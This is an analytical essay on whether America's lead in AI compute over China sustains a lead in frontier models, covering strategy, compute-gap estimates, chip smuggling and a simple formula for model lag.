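# Compute or applications: does a lead in computing power keep a country ahead in AI?

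## The two strategies and what they mean by leadership

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, but their strategies differ. American companies have spent most heavily on *compute*, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres, and on building the most capable models. Chinese companies have fewer and weaker chips, and their best models trail the American ones by some months. These companies and the Chinese government focus more on getting cheap, capable AI into factories, phones, public services and foreign markets. Whether a lead in compute will keep the United States ahead depends on facts about chips and models, and on what "ahead" means.

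### The layers of AI and the uses of compute

An AI product depends on several layers of technology. The bottom layer is chips, whose supply chain runs through many countries. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, puts American firms among the leaders in chip design, Taiwan ahead in advanced fabrication, and the Netherlands ahead in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Data centres house the chips, hundreds of thousands of them in the largest centres, and supply the electricity. Developers use the data centres to make models, and they or other firms turn the models into applications. An American application can depend on a Chinese model. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gives the example of Airbnb's customer-service agent, which relies heavily on Alibaba's model Qwen.

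Developers use compute for training, research experiments, and inference. In training, they run huge quantities of data through the chips and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Research experiments mostly happen before training and out of public view. They include small trial runs, ideas that fail, and models that the company decides not to release. *Inference* means running a trained model to answer requests or do work, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

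Final training runs get most of the attention, but they account for a small share of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs behind its released models. The shares were about 12% and 23% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The error bars are wide. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of actual computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

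According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute.

A country short of chips is therefore short of three things: big training runs, the experiments that show developers what is worth training, and the capacity to serve users. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes this argument when he says that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time.)

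Washington tries to limit China's computing power mainly through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The US Commerce Department applied them to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them in October 2022 and added restrictions in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have added controls of their own. In January 2026 Washington reopened a path for Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer, to sell its H200 chip to China, while Congress grew more interested in restricting *remote access*, the use of chips in another country through a cloud provider. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called these mixed signals.

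A lot of money depends on which chips the US allows companies to sell to China. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) report in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that Nvidia lobbied to sell China a newer chip, the B30A. Leading AI firms have told Washington that restrictions cut into the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. That may be true, but the firms also have a financial interest in saying it.

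### The case for compute

A country follows a *compute-centric strategy* when it seeks national advantage by holding the most compute and using it to build and run the strongest models. It follows an *application-centric strategy* when it seeks advantage by putting good, cheap AI to use in more firms, products and countries. Both are ideal types, or pure cases used for comparison, and no real country fits either exactly.

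Avi Parrack (2026) gives a clear recent statement of the compute-centric case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay on whether the United States could hold back frontier research for the sake of safety without losing to China. Parrack tentatively concludes that it could, arguing that the real American advantage is a lead in compute of about nine to one, not a few months' lead in research.

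Parrack sees two ways for compute to give a country an advantage. First, it can speed up research. As AI systems do more of AI research, a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. The returns diminish because research is hard to divide into parallel jobs. A leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research only 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Second, even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the country with nine times the compute could run roughly nine times as many AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

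These are rough estimates, and the ninefold figure assumes that the two countries' models need similar amounts of compute for the same job. That assumption may not hold, because Chinese laboratories have put much of their effort into efficiency.

The American position often rests on the belief that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks), is possible and perhaps near. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an economic version of this belief, in which American investors and officials expect frontier AI to transform productivity soon and justify historic levels of capital spending on that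 basis. A short lead at the right moment could be worth a great deal if they are right, and a cheap second-best model would be a poor substitute. But if they are wrong, or just early, the country has tied up a lot of capital in chips that age quickly.

### The case for applications

In testimony on 16 April 2026 to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Chan conceded a good deal to the compute-centric side. American models keep a clear lead across most tests. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone invested about $80 billion in 2025. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the contest came down to compute and AGI.

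Chan argues that Chinese policymakers mostly want AI as a general-purpose technology that raises output in manufacturing, health care, science, education and government. National programmes such as "AI Plus" promote its use in those sectors. Chinese developers therefore work on getting more out of each chip. They also try to win users by releasing *open-weight models*, whose published parameters let others run and adapt them, and they put AI into physical products such as cars, drones and humanoid robots, where China's manufacturing base helps.

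CSIS and JPMorganChase give similar economic reasons for this. A model that fits a particular commercial need can pay off sooner than a frontier model meant to do everything. In most real uses, a model that is 90% as capable and far cheaper to run will beat one that fewer customers can afford. Each deployment brings data and feedback that improve the product, and early gains can pay for better models and more infrastructure later. Low prices also open markets in developing countries, where the first supplier may keep its customers for years. JPMorganChase adds that in the Industrial Revolution and other periods of rapid technical change, wide adoption mattered at least as much as leading-edge discovery in deciding which societies gained.

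Chan attributes China's emphasis on applications to constraint as well as policy, since Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and less capital than American ones. China might behave quite differently if it could get all the chips it wanted, so this emphasis is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing thinks compute is unimportant. Chan likens China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project.

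Chan also told the committee that the adoption strategy "is paying off", but his evidence does not fully support that claim. It consists largely of download counts from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and examples such as Airbnb. These show reach among developers, but not that Chinese firms have become more productive. CSIS looked at surveys of actual use and found it unclear whether China has any advantage in *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy.

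Chan favours applications, but he would also keep export controls. He thinks they have slowed China in the near term, though they may speed up its chip industry in the longer run. But he would put most of the effort into electricity for data centres, American open-weight models, and compute for university researchers.

In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang recalls thinking that China was better placed in the long run because it had the electricity, the researchers and the coordinated effort to integrate AI, and lacked only compute. He has since changed his mind, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening. He also cites a weak Chinese economy and entrepreneurs' fear of the state.

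### Both countries mix the two

Many people in China want to build frontier AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about AGI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing also treats compute as a matter for the state. In 2022 it launched the National Unified Computing Power Network, which pools computing across the country much as a grid pools electricity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the network as China's most ambitious effort to centralise compute.

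The United States wants other countries to use American AI. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025 backs open-weight models, stronger enforcement of the controls on compute, and "full-stack" exports to allies, which cover every layer from chips to applications. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, argues for exporting American compute widely, though not to China. American firms also build applications, and Chan counts Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving technology.

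CSIS calls both strategies incomplete. It points out that American growth depends heavily on the building boom. Excluding data-centre equipment and software, GDP grew by 0.1% in the first half of 2025. In China, it says, low cloud adoption makes it harder to roll out software widely, and subsidies set off competition that reduces firms' profits. The two countries also depend on each other. Some 286 Chinese companies have listed their shares on American exchanges, and a growing number of American companies run Chinese models.

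### Four meanings of leadership

People disagree partly because they use "leadership" to mean different things. The most familiar meaning is having the best model. The United States leads in this sense, by six to nine months in Wang's estimate.

A country can also lead by running the most AI work. How much it can run depends on how much compute it gives to inference and how much each task takes. Models that use less compute per task can therefore make up for part of a chip shortage, though how large a part is an open question.

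Leadership can instead mean having the deepest use of AI in the economy, which depends on how many firms and workers use it, how often, and how much it changes what they produce. This is probably closest to what most governments ultimately want, but it is the hardest to measure.

Leadership can also mean that a country's models and services have the largest share of use worldwide. Measures of that share conflict. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, but American companies earn far more from theirs.

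A country can lead in AI by one meaning of leadership and trail by another. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% of working-age Chinese. CSIS converted those percentages to 57.9 million Americans and 150.4 million Chinese. So AI had spread further through the American population, but China had 2.6 times as many users. These figures don't measure which country ran more AI work, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as a programmer who runs several AI agents all day. Some use also counts for both countries. When Airbnb runs Qwen, it deepens American use of AI and adds to a Chinese model's share of world use.

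### Three claims to test

The choice between the strategies depends on three claims. The first is that leadership in compute sustains leadership in models. The United States has seven to nine times China's compute, on Wang's and Parrack's figures, yet its models lead by less than a year. Perhaps extra compute adds little capability, or followers can catch up without much of it, or the compute gap is too recent for its effects to show.

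Another claim is that allies can help the United States preserve its lead in compute. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold parts of the chip supply chain that China cannot yet replace, so American controls on chips and chipmaking tools work much better with their cooperation.

The last is that applications can offset a deficit in compute, but applications need compute too. Every customer-service agent or factory system that calls on a large model uses compute for inference, so the more widely a country adopts AI, the more chips it needs.

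## How large the compute gap is

A leading American AI developer has about ten times as much compute as a leading Chinese one, according to estimates that Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan published in December 2026. They put the average for the top five American developers at 1.37 million *B300-equivalents*, against 130,000 for the top five Chinese developers. A B300-equivalent is the number of chips of another kind needed to match the processing speed of one B300, a recent Nvidia chip. Their 80% interval for the ratio is 6 to 18, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than tenfold.

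Pilz and Khan also worked out the ratio in other ways:

| What they compare | US to China | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, by where the chips are | about 11 to 1 | Which country has the hardware within its borders |
| All compute, by who uses it | 8.1 to 1 | How much AI work each country's organisations can do |
| Top five developers, by processing speed | about 10 to 1 | How much the leading laboratories can train and experiment |
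| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 | How much the leading laboratories can serve to users |

Parrack's figure of nine to one falls in the middle of these. Khan is not neutral, because the case for export controls depends partly on a large American lead and Khan co-wrote the 2025 paper on whether to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. But the ratios differ for reasons unrelated to politics. To calculate any of them, a researcher has to count chips, convert them to a common unit, decide whether a chip belongs to the country where it is located or to the country of the firm using it, and choose whether to compare countries or laboratories.

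### Counting the chips

No government publishes a count of AI chips, and the companies that buy them rarely disclose how many they have bought. So researchers often estimate the total from spending. Chinese companies reportedly spent $5 billion in 2023 on the A800 and H800, two chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At about $25,000 each, that comes to about 200,000 chips.

Epoch AI does this for the whole world. It takes the chip makers' revenue, estimates average prices, and divides the resulting number of chips among buyers. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split that half between them. It then checks the result against each company's total capital spending. For example, when Epoch assumed that Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, it found that Nvidia chips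 would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in the middle of a building boom. That looked wrong, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. There is a fair amount of judgement in these numbers. The world total that came out of Epoch's sales data in January 2026 was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip, which Epoch uses as its unit.)

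Another way to measure the gap is to look for the machines themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, built for Epoch AI from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of training runs. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. This method shows where machines are, but the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Coverage is also uneven, with about 43% of Meta's chips included, none of Apple's, and almost none of the Nvidia chips made for China. The researchers warn that adding a single large system can change the distribution significantly.

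A third way to estimate compute is from electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from this figure that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has published its power use over several years, so estimates for the others are even less certain.

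### Smuggled chips

Sales revenue doesn't show where a chip ends up. Epoch's ownership model counts the Nvidia chips sold openly in China and all of Huawei's Ascend chips as China's, but it has no separate estimate for smuggled chips. In an April 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Malaysia may be one route, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

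The national ratio depends heavily on where in this range the true figure lies. If the median of 660,000 is a third of China's compute, the total is about 2 million H100-equivalents. The total would be about 1.6 million with Juniewicz's low figure for smuggling and about 2.9 million with the high one. A national ratio of 10 to 1 at the median would therefore be 12 to 1 at the low figure and 7 to 1 at the high figure, with nothing else changed.

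A more recent estimate is nearer the high end. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If those chips deliver as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, that is roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, twice Juniewicz's median. Another year of smuggling may explain part of the difference.

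### Converting chips to a common unit

Counting chips gives a badly misleading measure of computing power, because some chips are many times faster than others. Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) describes the B30A, which Nvidia wanted to sell to China, as having half the performance of a B300 and more than 12 times that of the H20, an older chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. At that ratio, 8,400 B30As would add more processing speed than 100,000 H20s. To compare manufacturers, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. They conclude that Huawei's output of compute will be about 1/25 of Nvidia's.

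A chip calculates faster with less precise numbers because they have fewer bits to store and move. Developers used to train models with 32-bit numbers, moved to 16-bit in the late 2010s, and are now partly moving to 8-bit. Epoch AI rates each chip by its maximum 8-bit speed.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of unit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the American machines in the supercomputer dataset could do 910 exaflop/s and the Chinese ones 190, a ratio of just under 5 to 1. (An exaflop/s is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second.) In H100-equivalents, the same machines came to 850,000 and 110,000, or 7.7 to 1. Pilz and colleagues calculated H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a chip with no 8-bit mode counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit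 comparison. This evidently lowers the Chinese total proportionally more than the American one. The text of the paper gives the American lead as "almost 9 times", which matches neither ratio.

Which format's rating is useful depends on the developer. A 16-bit rating is of little use to a developer who trains in 8-bit, but developers can't benefit from the faster 8-bit speed if their chips or software don't support 8-bit training.

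Speed ratings also ignore memory. The H100 and its successor, the H200, contain the same processor die, so they have the same speed rating. But the H200 has six stacks of advanced memory, while the H100 has five older stacks, and the Institute for Progress notes that this makes the H200 better at inference. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but performs about as well on some inference workloads because of its high *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor.

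Pilz and Khan put the gap between the top five developers in each country at 10 to 1 when they measure speed and 6.2 to 1 when they measure bandwidth, because the Chinese laboratories' chips have more bandwidth for each unit of speed. The speed ratio is the better guide to training, which depends mostly on speed, and the bandwidth ratio is better for serving models, which often depends on bandwidth.

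Both ratios are based on the chips' theoretical performance. Actual performance also depends on the network that links the chips and the software that runs them. AMD's MI300X is faster than the H100 on paper, but SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large training runs. Pilz and colleagues expect Chinese chips to have a similar problem, since they lack anything as mature as CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A Chinese laboratory with 100,000 B300-equivalents of Huawei chips can probably do less training than an American laboratory with 100,000 B300s, so the 10-to-1 ratio may understate the gap in training.

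### Where the chips are and who uses them

*Installed compute* is compute physically located in a country, whoever uses it. *Accessible compute* is what a country's firms can use, including what they rent abroad. The United States leads China by about 11 to 1 in installed compute and 8.1 to 1 in accessible compute. The gap in accessible compute is smaller mainly because Chinese companies rent chips in other countries.

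Chinese firms' rented compute adds roughly a third to what China has at home. Suppose China has 1 unit at home and the United States has 11. Chinese firms renting only from third countries would need 0.36 units to bring the ratio down to 8.1. If they rented only from data centres in the United States, they would need slightly less, 0.32 units, because each rented unit would also come off the American total. This estimate is rough, since American firms also use data centres abroad and firms from other countries rent American ones.

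Chinese firms can do useful work with rented chips, but only as long as the provider and American rules on remote access allow it.

Ownership is a third possible basis for comparison, and it makes the gap look larger still. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projects China's compute ownership in 2026 at less than 5% of America's, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But if an American company puts chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese customer, those chips count as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Ownership is also a poor guide to who is doing frontier research, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explicitly warns that it tracks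 ownership, not usage.

### Countries or laboratories

National totals include all uses of AI chips, from university research to a bank's fraud detection. A frontier model comes from one company, so it makes more sense to compare developers when the question is who can build the best model.

The compute ratio between the top five American and top five Chinese developers, about 10 to 1, is higher than the 8.1 to 1 between all American and all Chinese users. The top five American developers therefore use a share of their country's compute that is something like 30% larger than the share the top five Chinese developers use. China has less compute and also spreads a larger share of it among smaller users.

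Compute is distributed very unevenly even among the leading Chinese laboratories. Pilz and Khan credit ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with about 350,000 B300-equivalents. The top five average 130,000, or 650,000 in total, so ByteDance has more than half and the other four average about 75,000 each. DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese laboratory abroad, has about 35,000. The average top-five American developer has about ten times as much compute as the average top-five Chinese one, but four times as much as ByteDance and nearly forty times as much as DeepSeek.

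The American developers are closer together in compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 run from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, a factor of less than three. Google DeepMind's interval is especially wide, from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Estimates for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the same problem, since these companies also run huge consumer apps or cloud businesses. Wrongly including the chips that run ByteDance's video recommendations would overstate how much compute China's largest laboratory has.

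### China's official figures

Chinese official statistics put China ahead of the United States. In a white paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, credits China with about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" (the usual Chinese term for AI compute) capacity and the United States with 31%, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025). In the supercomputer dataset, the United States leads by nearly five to one, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

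The age of the data may explain much of this difference. Qian and Liu don't say which year their shares describe. In the supercomputer dataset, China's share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. If the CAICT data are from around 2022, the two sources roughly agree about China. That agreement may be partly luck, because Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether the 2022 peak was real or came from gaps in their data. But a fall after 2022 would make sense, because the US government first restricted chip sales to China that October, and American companies began buying far more AI chips soon afterwards.

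The two sources may also cover different machines. The supercomputer dataset excludes machines with less than 1% of the leading machine's performance at the time, a cutoff of about 2,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. An official tally of national capacity could easily include thousands of smaller and older installations. The market-research firm IDC, for example, estimated China's total 16-bit capacity at 725 exaflop/s at the end of 2024, five times what Pilz and colleagues found there.

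Even under a broader definition, though, the 39% figure is wrong for 2025. The American machines in the dataset totalled 910 exaflop/s in March 2025, more than IDC's total for all of China, and the dataset covers only a tenth to a fifth of what exists. Scaling up for the missing machines puts the United States at roughly 6 to 13 times IDC's Chinese total. Epoch's other estimates support this. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of a world total of 15 million or more, its share was at most about 13%. Five American companies also own 71% of the world's AI compute, so the American share could hardly be 31% unless those companies keep most of their chips abroad.

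Number formats may add to the confusion, because a 16-bit figure in one country's total can't be compared directly with a 32-bit figure in another's. Pilz and colleagues found that official Chinese announcements often give a performance figure without its precision, and leave out the type and number of chips. Some report a total for a whole computing zone, or count server racks.

Qian and Liu also report that the United States has 5,381 data centres and China about 449, a ratio of 12 to 1. The similarity to Pilz and Khan's 11 to 1 is a coincidence, because a data centre can be anything from a single floor of web servers to a campus with 200,000 AI chips.

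### Whether the gap is growing

The published ratios suggest that the gap has widened, but the margin of error on either could account for the difference. Measured by location and processing speed, the American lead was 7.7 to 1 in the March 2025 dataset and is about 11 to 1 in the December 2026 estimates. Pilz worked on both, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the earlier one comes from a small and uneven sample of machines.

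The growth on the American side is much clearer. Epoch's medians for its five American developers average about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Pilz and Khan's average is 1.37 million B300-equivalents, and a B300 is at least twice as fast as an H100. If the two lists cover roughly the same companies, the average has more than doubled since the end of 2025.

Chinese developers would have had to double their own compute to keep the ratio where it was. Huawei can't supply that alone if its output is a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Nvidia sells worldwide, so comparing the two companies' output doesn't directly show what each country receives, but Huawei's output is smaller relative to Nvidia's than the 1-to-11 ratio of the existing stocks. China's share will probably keep falling unless it continues to buy, rent or smuggle large numbers of foreign chips.

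## How compute becomes a lead in frontier models

Leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, but their models are only months ahead. Much of the reason is that a follower whose compute is growing fast will soon have as much as the leader had a short time ago, and it can often use the leader's methods too. At current growth rates, a simple formula converts a tenfold advantage in compute into a lead of about a year. The formula would badly understate the lead if AI systems took over most AI research and their discoveries stayed inside the company that made them.

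### From chips to capability

Developers turn compute into capability by training bigger models, running more experiments, letting models reason for longer when in use, and, increasingly, using AI systems to do AI research.

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so larger training runs may well exist.

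Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. More compute lowers the loss quite predictably, but each further improvement takes more compute than the last. In *reinforcement learning*, the second stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

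Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without any improvement in pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed pretraining loss rises 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). So a developer that can't afford a bigger pretraining run can keep improving its models for some time, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

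Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. A model that writes pages of working for every question needs far more compute than one that answers at once. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time these reasoning models appeared. It can't cleanly separate the effects of longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning, because both arrived within the same few months. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, came from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

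Experiments take up most research compute, and the amount they need is growing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A laboratory whose compute grows more slowly than that will gradually lose the ability to make such discoveries itself, though it can still copy them.

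The use of AI systems as researchers is growing fastest. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Anthropic now reports how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI-driven work was still a minor use there in one week of July 2026, taking about 12% of research and development compute, while safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

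### How much compute one model needs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute went to final training runs, those runs used only 0.5–0.75% of the world's total.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. On these figures, all of China has about as much compute as OpenAI. China could match OpenAI's final training runs with 5–8% of its compute, but matching all of OpenAI's research and development, which uses about half of the company's compute, would take half to three-quarters of China's.

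If it stopped all other work, an average top-five American developer could do the 940 septillion operations needed to train GPT-6 Astra in about 5 days. ByteDance would need about three weeks, and DeepSeek about six months. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and these estimates assume that developers get 40% of that in training and that each B300 counts as two H100s.

No developer could do this in practice, because its chips are spread across many places and most are being used for experiments and customers. But ByteDance evidently has enough chips for a run of Astra's size. It is much shorter of the compute needed for failed attempts, developing the next model and serving users. DeepSeek would struggle to do even one such run.

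CSIS argues that total national compute matters less than whether China can concentrate enough of it in at least one laboratory. When the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, CSIS judged that China could assemble a cluster of that size from modified, smuggled and domestic chips. It expected this approach to fail in the long run because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030.

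Current growth rates support that warning. Astra's run would have occupied about 7% of China's end-2025 compute for 100 days. If the largest runs keep growing 4.3-fold a year while China's compute grows 2.5-fold, that share will grow about 1.7-fold a year and reach roughly 60% by 2030. Developers may well slow the growth of their runs before then, because they would reach limits of their own.

### The access effect and the performance effect

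A leader can stay ahead even though its achievements keep getting cheaper to copy. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a small model. A developer that spends *i* dollars on training compute gets performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and depends on the hardware, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and depends on the algorithms. Both improve over time.

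The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls every year, so more developers can afford it. This is the *access effect*. For example, training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance a developer can get for a given budget also rises every year, for rich and poor developers alike. This is the *performance effect*.

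Pilz and colleagues describe how, as training becomes more efficient, the largest investor reaches a given capability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual does. By then the largest investor has used the same improvements to go much further. Similarly, cheaper training lets Chinese laboratories match last year's American models, but it also lets American laboratories build more capable ones this year.

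The leader loses this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. The ceiling can also be practical, as when a content filter already catches most harmful phrases and a better model would add little value for its owner. China's emphasis on applications makes most sense for uses like these. It makes less sense where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading, because even a slightly better model can win most of the gains.

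### A formula for the lag

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of *model lag*, the time a follower takes to match a capability level after the leader reaches it. The estimate uses *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose that effective compute determines capability and that both sides use the same algorithms. Suppose also that the leader always has *R* times the follower's compute and that each side's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year.

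If the leader has effective compute *E* today, the follower has *E*/*R*. After *L* years the follower has (*E*/*R*) × *g*ᴸ. It reaches the leader's present level when this equals *E*, so

*g*ᴸ = *R*, which gives *L* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

If *R* is 10 and only the hardware improves, by a factor of 2.5 a year, the lag is ln 10 / ln 2.5 years, or about 30 months. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, *g* is 7.5 and the lag falls to about 14 months.

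The factor of 2.5 comes from chip sales. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the amount of AI compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total stock grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year. But the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. Because a dollar tends to buy more computation each year, the developers' physical compute may have grown even faster than their spending.

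*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models.

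An experiment with small models suggests slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 90 million times fewer than Astra's, and some algorithms improve efficiency only in large runs.

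The table applies these estimates to the ten-to-one average gap between the two countries' top five developers and to ByteDance's four-to-one gap.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | *g* | Lag at 10 to 1 | Lag at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (new chips worldwide) | 1.9× (Patel and Han) | 4.75 | 18 months | 11 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 14 months | 8 months |
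| 3× (OpenAI's spending) | 3× | 9 | 13 months | 8 months |
| 4× (Anthropic's spending) | 3× | 12 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 4× | 4× (Amodei's guess) | 16 | 10 months | 6 months |

Most of the four-to-one figures are close to the six-to-nine-month lead that Dan Wang sees in practice. This match only weakly supports the formula, because its inputs are uncertain enough to produce a wide range of lags.

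Large changes in the compute gap change the lag only modestly, because the lag depends on the logarithm of *R*. At *g* = 12, doubling the gap adds a little over three months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates that strict American enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 sales, would double the gap from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By the formula, this would lengthen the lag from about 9 months to 12.

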